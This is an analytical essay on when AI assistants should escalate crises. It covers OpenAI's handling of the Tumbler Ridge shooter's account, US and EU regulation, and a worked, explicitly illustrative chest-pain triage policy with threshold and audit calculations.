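In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life, according to Canadian police, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral required at the time.

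The detector worked and people reviewed the case, so the outcome depended on the threshold for referral. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, the means and the timing to ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under the new criteria.

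That admission is important, but it doesn't show that the new threshold is right or that a referral would have prevented the shooting, which happened eight months later. Any threshold loose enough to include this account also includes others whose owners would never have hurt anyone, and OpenAI has not published how many.

According to the letter, the work on the new criteria also dates to "several months" earlier, which suggests it began before the shooting. A company that loosens a threshold can recheck closed cases against the new one, as Noora Health could rerun old messages through edited rules. If the looser criteria were in force before February, rechecking might have found this account in time.

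Banning the account did not keep her off ChatGPT. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching repeat offenders had missed. A ban also does not warn the people a user might hurt.

Outsiders still can't check whether the reviewers applied the old criterion correctly. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, alleging that the company chose not to warn the police. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company would not give the province the conversations. OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026). *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) points out that no court has ever applied a duty to warn to an AI company.

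OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no earlier figure, so it is unclear how much the new criteria changed the number of referrals. It plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). To judge the threshold for referral, readers would need to know how many accounts the staff reviewed, how many they referred and what the police found.

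### What California and other states require

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. *The Rest of the West*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, explains that general assistants may therefore fall under the law even if companionship isn't their main purpose.

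California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars an operator from offering such a chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details online. From July 2027 operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report, containing:

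- the number of crisis referrals the chatbot issued in the previous calendar year
- the protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
- the protocols that prohibit the chatbot from responding in certain ways about suicide

The office will post data from these reports. Anyone whom a violation injures can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. A chatbot that issued 10,000 could have missed 100 people in crisis or 10,000, and some of those it referred may only have been quoting a song. An earlier draft of the law, summarised by the California State Assembly, would also have required operators to count how often suicidal thoughts came up and to have outside auditors inspect their systems, but the final law includes neither requirement. The count would have had a similar weakness, because operators can count only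 what they detect. The audits would have been more useful, because an auditor could read a sample of conversations that received no referral.

New York has had a similar law since November 2025, which also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027. Oregon's requires "additional intervention" if a user continues to express distress, but doesn't define the phrase. A Virginia bill that never became law would have required reasonable efforts to notify emergency services or the police in some high-risk cases.

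California has since gone further for minors. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that a law the governor signed in September 2026 will require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Many parents would want to know, but the alert could increase the danger for a teenager who is suicidal because of a parent's violence, and a rule without exceptions doesn't let a reviewer take that into account.

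### Missed crises and false reports

Escalation can mean showing a hotline number, texting a friend, calling a parent or sending police to the user's home, and a mistake does more harm at each step. An assistant can offer a hotline number on weak evidence because an unnecessary one is a minor irritation, but an unnecessary police visit can frighten or injure someone. The 988 Lifeline warns that contact with emergency services can be "traumatic and dangerous". Since very few users are about to hurt themselves or others, most of the people flagged by even a good detector will not be about to do so.

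Privacy also affects safety, because a user who fears that an honest answer will bring the police may stop confiding in the assistant, which then can't suggest a crisis line. Companies should therefore tell users in advance what they may report and to whom. Trusted Contact does this well, because users choose who will be notified and get a warning before that happens.

OpenAI's different treatment of suicide and violence is defensible for similar reasons. A suicidal user bears much of the harm if a police visit goes wrong, and a less invasive option is often available. A user who plans to attack a school endangers people who have no say and don't know they are at risk. Respecting the user's wishes can't protect those people, so a referral without the user's consent is easier to justify.

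This argument doesn't fully cover a suicidal user who is already in danger. 988 counsellors will send help without consent during an attempt, but they first try to talk to the person and can often find out what is happening. OpenAI would be acting on text alone and might not know where the user is. If it began sending emergency services, it would need people who could contact the user first.

Whatever threshold a company chooses, it needs to look for both false reports and missed cases. It can find false reports by asking the police what they found, and by having a supervisor check each referral for a less invasive alternative, as 988 does with dispatches. Missed cases are harder to find. The company would have to reread a sample of the accounts its reviewers decided not to refer, including those they banned.

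## A worked escalation policy for an AI assistant

A developer who wants to combine rules with judgment has to write down where each applies. The policy below does this for a general assistant when a user mentions chest pain in an adult. It is an illustration, not medical advice. The symptoms and time limits are plausible, but clinicians would have to write and test the real ones.

| Part | Content |
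|---|---|
| Trigger | The user, or another adult the user is writing about, has chest pain, pressure or tightness, or had it in the past 24 hours. A model decides whether this applies and starts the policy if in doubt |
| First reply | "If you're struggling to breathe, have fainted or have broken out in a cold sweat, call an ambulance now." The questions follow |
| Questions | (1) Struggling to breathe? (2) Fainted? (3) Cold sweat? (4) Pain spreading to an arm, the neck, jaw or back? (5) Pressure, tightness or weight? (6) Has it lasted ten minutes or more? (7) Heart disease? (8) Did effort bring it on? (9) Sore to touch after a strain or knock? |
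| Dispositions | Ambulance, emergency department now, doctor today, home care |
| Rule 1 | "Yes" to 1, 2 or 3: ambulance |
| Rule 2 | "Yes" to 4, or to both 5 and 6: ambulance |
| Rule 3 | "Yes" to 7 or 8: emergency department now |
| Rule 4 | "Yes" to 9: home care |
| No rule matches | The model chooses, but nothing less urgent than a doctor today |
| Unknown | Ask, if the answer could make the advice more urgent. If the user still can't say after one repeat, advise them to ring a nurse line now |
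| Safety-net text | "If the pain comes back, spreads or gets worse, or you feel breathless or faint, call an ambulance. If it's still there this time tomorrow, see a doctor, even if nothing else has changed." |
| Override | The model may choose more urgent care than a rule does, and must record why. It may not choose less urgent care |
| Log entry | Policy version, each answer (yes, no or unknown) with the user's own words, the rule that applied, any override and its reason, the advice, and whether the user replied |
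| Owner | Dr Ana Reyes, a fictional clinical safety lead |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or within two days of a suspected missed emergency |

A language model fills in the nine answers, a rule engine applies the four rules in order, and the model writes a reply giving the disposition. Noora Health divides the work similarly, but its system doesn't write to patients. The override rule allows only upgrades because the Dutch evidence supports upgrades better than downgrades. If the model upgrades a large share of cases, as Dutch nurses did with chest pain, Dr Reyes should suspect a problem with the rules.

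### A tight chest after carrying boxes

Suppose a man who wants help with a presentation mentions that his chest has felt tight since he carried some boxes upstairs. The assistant puts the presentation aside, gives the ambulance warning, and asks how long the tightness has lasted and whether the pain spreads. He replies that it has lasted about twenty minutes, but that he is breathing normally and has probably pulled a muscle.

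Rule 2 applies because he has had tightness for more than ten minutes, so the assistant tells him to call an ambulance. He didn't say whether the pain spreads, but the assistant doesn't need to ask again, since no answer could make the advice more urgent.

He may be right about the muscle, but the rule for strains comes last, so his explanation can't cancel the rule for tightness. A model deciding by judgment alone might have accepted his explanation, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when a friend played down a diabetic emergency. The model in this policy could still make a similar mistake one step earlier, by recording "no" for tightness because he called it a pulled muscle. The log includes his words, so a reviewer could find that error.

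### A burning chest after cleaning the shower

A woman writes that her chest burns a little when she breathes in. It started after she cleaned the shower with bleach and a limescale remover. She answers "no" to all nine questions, so no rule matches and the model has to choose.

The model knows that bleach and acidic cleaners together release chlorine gas, and that lung injury from the gas can get worse over several hours. It advises her to stay out of the bathroom and go to an emergency department now, which is more urgent than the required minimum. The log entry might look like this:

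| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy version | Chest pain 1.0 |
| Answers 1 to 9 | All "no" |
| User's words | "burns a bit when I breathe in" |
| Rule applied | None |
| Fact outside the nine questions | Fumes from bleach and limescale remover |
| Advice and reason | Emergency department now, because the lungs may get worse later |
| User's reply | Her sister will drive her |
| For Dr Reyes | Consider a question about smoke and fumes |

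Judgment caught something the rule writers had not thought of. With the rules alone, the advice would have been whatever the system defaults to when no rule matches. In Noora Health's system, that default is "not an emergency", and Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that the system will miss emergencies its rules don't cover.

### How likely an emergency has to be

The authors of the rules need a way to decide which answers justify an ambulance, and the model needs one for cases without a rule. Suppose the chance of an emergency is *p*. If the assistant doesn't escalate, the expected harm is *p* × C_miss, where C_miss is the harm of missing an emergency. If it does escalate, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × C_false, where C_false is the harm of a false alarm. Escalating is better when

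*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false,

which means that the assistant should escalate when

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The threshold rises to about 5% if a miss is 20 times as bad, and falls to about 0.5% if it is 200 times as bad. Medical knowledge helps estimate *p*, but the ratio is a value judgment, so the policy should state it and Dr Reyes should approve it. The developer can also give the ratio to the model for cases that no rule covers, as Yamin and colleagues did in their experiment.

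### Which questions are worth asking

The formula assumes that the assistant must decide now, but the assistant can often ask a question first. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for deciding when a doctor should order a test before treating a patient. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

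A question to a user works like a test. Suppose that 80% of people with an emergency would answer "yes" to a certain question, and so would 20% of everyone else. A "yes" then multiplies the odds of an emergency by 4 (80/20), and a "no" divides them by 4 (20/80). With an escalation threshold of 2%:

| Chance before asking | After "yes" | After "no" | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.05% | Don't escalate, whatever the answer |
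| 2% | 7.5% | 0.5% | Ask, because the answer decides |
| 20% | 50% | 5.9% | Escalate without waiting |

The question can change the advice only if the chance before asking is between about 0.5% and 7.4%. Pauker and Kassirer also count the risks of the test. Here the main risk is the delay while the user types an answer, so the useful range is somewhat narrower.

The National Academies give an example of a test that isn't worth doing for diagnosis. An abnormal exercise test would put a patient's chance of disease at 98%, and a normal one would still leave it at 76%. Similarly, the assistant shouldn't keep questioning a man whose chest has been tight for twenty minutes, because hardly any answer he could give would bring the chance below 2%.

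### Eight real alarms and 999 false ones

Most people who write to a general assistant aren't ill. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 conversations involve an emergency, and that a detector has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It would flag 8 of the 10 emergencies and 999 of the other 9,990 conversations, so only 0.8% of its alarms would be real.

That is below the 2% threshold. If the assistant told everyone it flagged to call an ambulance, it would prevent 8 misses and cause 999 false alarms. The developer considers one miss as bad as 50 false alarms, so preventing 8 misses would justify only 400 false alarms, and by that measure users would be better off without the detector.

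The worked policy avoids this problem because its trigger only starts the questions. Suppose the questions correctly identify 90% of the flagged emergencies and clear 90% of the flagged non-emergencies. About 7 emergencies and 100 false alarms would remain, so about 7% of the people advised to call an ambulance would need one. Preventing 7 misses justifies about 350 false alarms, and the policy causes only about 100. This assumes that the questions don't fail on the same cases as the detector. The policy still misses the 2 emergencies that the detector missed, because the assistant never asks those users the questions.

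### Advising the user or calling someone else

The threshold depends on what the assistant does when it escalates, because a false alarm does more harm if the assistant calls an ambulance itself. If a false call were 10 times as bad as unnecessary advice, the threshold would rise to 10/60, or about 17%.

Even that is too low if the user has already received good advice, because the call helps only users who wouldn't have followed the advice. Suppose 70% would follow it, which is about the share of older Australian callers who went to emergency or urgent care when told to. The call would then prevent only 30% of the harm from a miss, or 15 units instead of 50.

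| Response | Harm of a false alarm | Harm prevented in an emergency | Escalate above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise the user to call an ambulance | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Call for a user who can't call | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Call for a user who has a 70% chance of following the advice | 10 | 15 | 40% |

In the example above, the 7% chance after the questions is high enough to justify advice but not a call, so under the worked policy the assistant never calls anyone. A developer who wanted to add calls should start with users who say they can't reach a phone or stand up, since advice is of little use to them and their chance of an emergency is high.

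### How many conversations to audit

To look for missed emergencies, Dr Reyes could have clinicians read a random sample of the conversations that nobody escalated. If the true rate of misses is *r*, the chance that *n* conversations contain none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* × *r* is about 3. So if a sample contains no misses, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To conclude that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, she needs 3,000 conversations with no misses. One miss in the 3,000 would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 630.

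Even a clean sample of 3,000 is weak evidence when emergencies are this rare. An assistant that never escalated would miss 10 emergencies in 10,000 conversations, which is exactly 1 in 1,000. The detector with 80% sensitivity misses 2 in about 9,000 unflagged conversations, so roughly half of all samples of 3,000 would contain at least one miss. A good detector could therefore easily fail the audit, and a pass would only just rule out an assistant that never escalates.

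Dr Reyes could do a better audit by sampling users who reported chest pain but whom the assistant did not send to emergency care, since misses are most likely among them. By the policy's own values, that advice is justified only if less than 2% of these users had an emergency, and finding no emergencies in a sample of 150 is enough to support that (3/150 = 2%). This audit can't find users whose chest pain never triggered the policy. To find them, she could have a second, more sensitive model flag possible cases for clinicians to read, and also check some conversations at random.

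Clinicians also overlook some of the misses they read. If they recognise only 80% of them, the random sample has to grow from 3,000 to 3,750. A transcript also can't show that a user had a heart attack the next morning, so the developer should ask some users who consent what happened afterwards.

### The European Union's AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists systems for triaging patients in emergency healthcare as high-risk. High-risk systems must automatically record events throughout their lifetime. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they fall under EU product laws, such as the law on medical devices.

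The date that applies to triage software depends on whether the software is a medical device. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) place triage systems that aren't medical devices under Annex III. Triage software that is a medical device follows the product route if an independent body has to assess it. A lawyer interviewed in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) says that in practice this means roughly Class IIa devices and above, and that simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves are not high-risk. Self-certified triage software may be an exception, because the draft places emergency triage systems under Annex III when the product route doesn't apply.

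It is less clear whether a general assistant counts as a triage system. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a chatbot that assesses the urgency of messages to emergency mental health services. They also include software that listens to emergency calls for signs of danger, like the cardiac arrest tool in Copenhagen. Software that only transcribes such calls and picks out keywords is not high-risk. In the worked policy, the model records symptoms, which resembles transcription, but the rules then assign an urgency, which is closer to the high-risk examples.

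Classification depends largely on a system's intended purpose, which could discourage developers from writing safety rules. A detailed chest pain policy is evidence that a company intends its assistant to triage people, so a company might prefer to leave chest pain to the model's training and publish a disclaimer. The final guidelines should make clear that writing a safety rule doesn't by itself turn an assistant into a triage product. The draft guidelines are not legally binding, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes them as the best available guide to how authorities will apply the law.

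The text of the law in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* requires the logs to help identify risks, monitor the system after release and check how it operates. The worked policy's log would serve all three purposes. A log of only the user's messages and the assistant's replies would be weaker, because it wouldn't show which rule applied or whether the model overrode it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records should also show who was responsible for what, whether human oversight took place and how people repaired errors. For the woman with the burning chest, that would mean recording when Dr Reyes read the entry and what she changed.

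### The FDA's test for clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but American law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. One condition is that a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) recommends that developers support this review by describing in plain language how the software works, which data it relies on and how well it did in clinical tests. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown.

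The worked policy's log would provide much of this, since it records the rule and keeps "unknown" separate from "no". But the policy would still not qualify for the exemption, which covers only recommendations to health professionals, because the assistant advises the user directly. Faruq and Deoras give the example of a program that calculates insulin doses for patients, which remains a device partly for this reason.

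Urgency also counts against it. The FDA reasons that people rely too much on automated advice when they have no time to consider anything else. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems can therefore escape enforcement, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not defined which decisions are "time-critical", but how to respond to a possible heart attack surely is one. Written rules help a reviewer the next day much more than they help a frightened user in the moment.

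The January 2026 guidance doesn't settle how the FDA will treat general assistants. In August the agency published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper's framework would assess risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. Under that framework, an assistant that calls an ambulance would generally carry more risk than one that advises the user to call, which fits the higher threshold for calls. The discussion paper isn't policy, and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the agency received hundreds of comments on it.

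### Gaps, growth and gaming

Critics of written rules object that real cases fall between them. The conceptual paper *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that organisations give an AI system the procedure but not the exceptions that experienced staff know. It also criticises vague instructions such as "complex cases go to a human", because these don't specify what the human has to find out. The worked policy is more specific, because when a user can't say whether the pain spreads, the assistant sends them to a nurse line and can tell them which question the nurse needs to settle.

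Li and Zhao also suggest that, after a failure, the organisation should adjust a limit, such as the ten minutes in rule 2, if the existing questions could have captured the problem. If they couldn't, as with the chlorine gas, it should add a new question. An organisation that instead adds a separate prohibition after every incident accumulates guardrails that nobody understands.

A second objection is that rule sets become unmanageable. Noora Health's rule set grew by about a fifth in the months after launch. The worked policy has nine questions with three possible answers each, or 19,683 combinations, and a tenth question would triple that. A computer can check all of them for contradictions in seconds, as Lyu and colleagues did with a larger set. It is harder to keep the policy simple enough for Dr Reyes to predict what a change will do. It helps to keep a separate policy for each complaint,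 as the Schmitt-Thompson protocols do. At each review, she should also have to justify every rule again using the cases it decided, and delete any rule that no longer changes the advice.

Users may also learn which answers trigger a rule. Dutch nurses adjusted what they entered to get the urgency they wanted, and some users will probably do the same. This does limited harm in the case of chest pain, because someone who exaggerates gets only unnecessary advice, and someone who hides the tightness to avoid being told to call an ambulance could have ignored that advice anyway. Users who read the published rules also learn the warning signs of a heart attack.

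Gaming matters more when a rule leads to something users badly want or want to avoid, such as a faster appointment or a report to the police. A person planning an attack who knew that naming a target would trigger a referral could leave out the name. For such rules, a company should keep the exact detection signals private and let reviewers escalate cases that don't match them. Outside auditors would then need access to the private part of the policy, since nobody else could check whether the company follows it.
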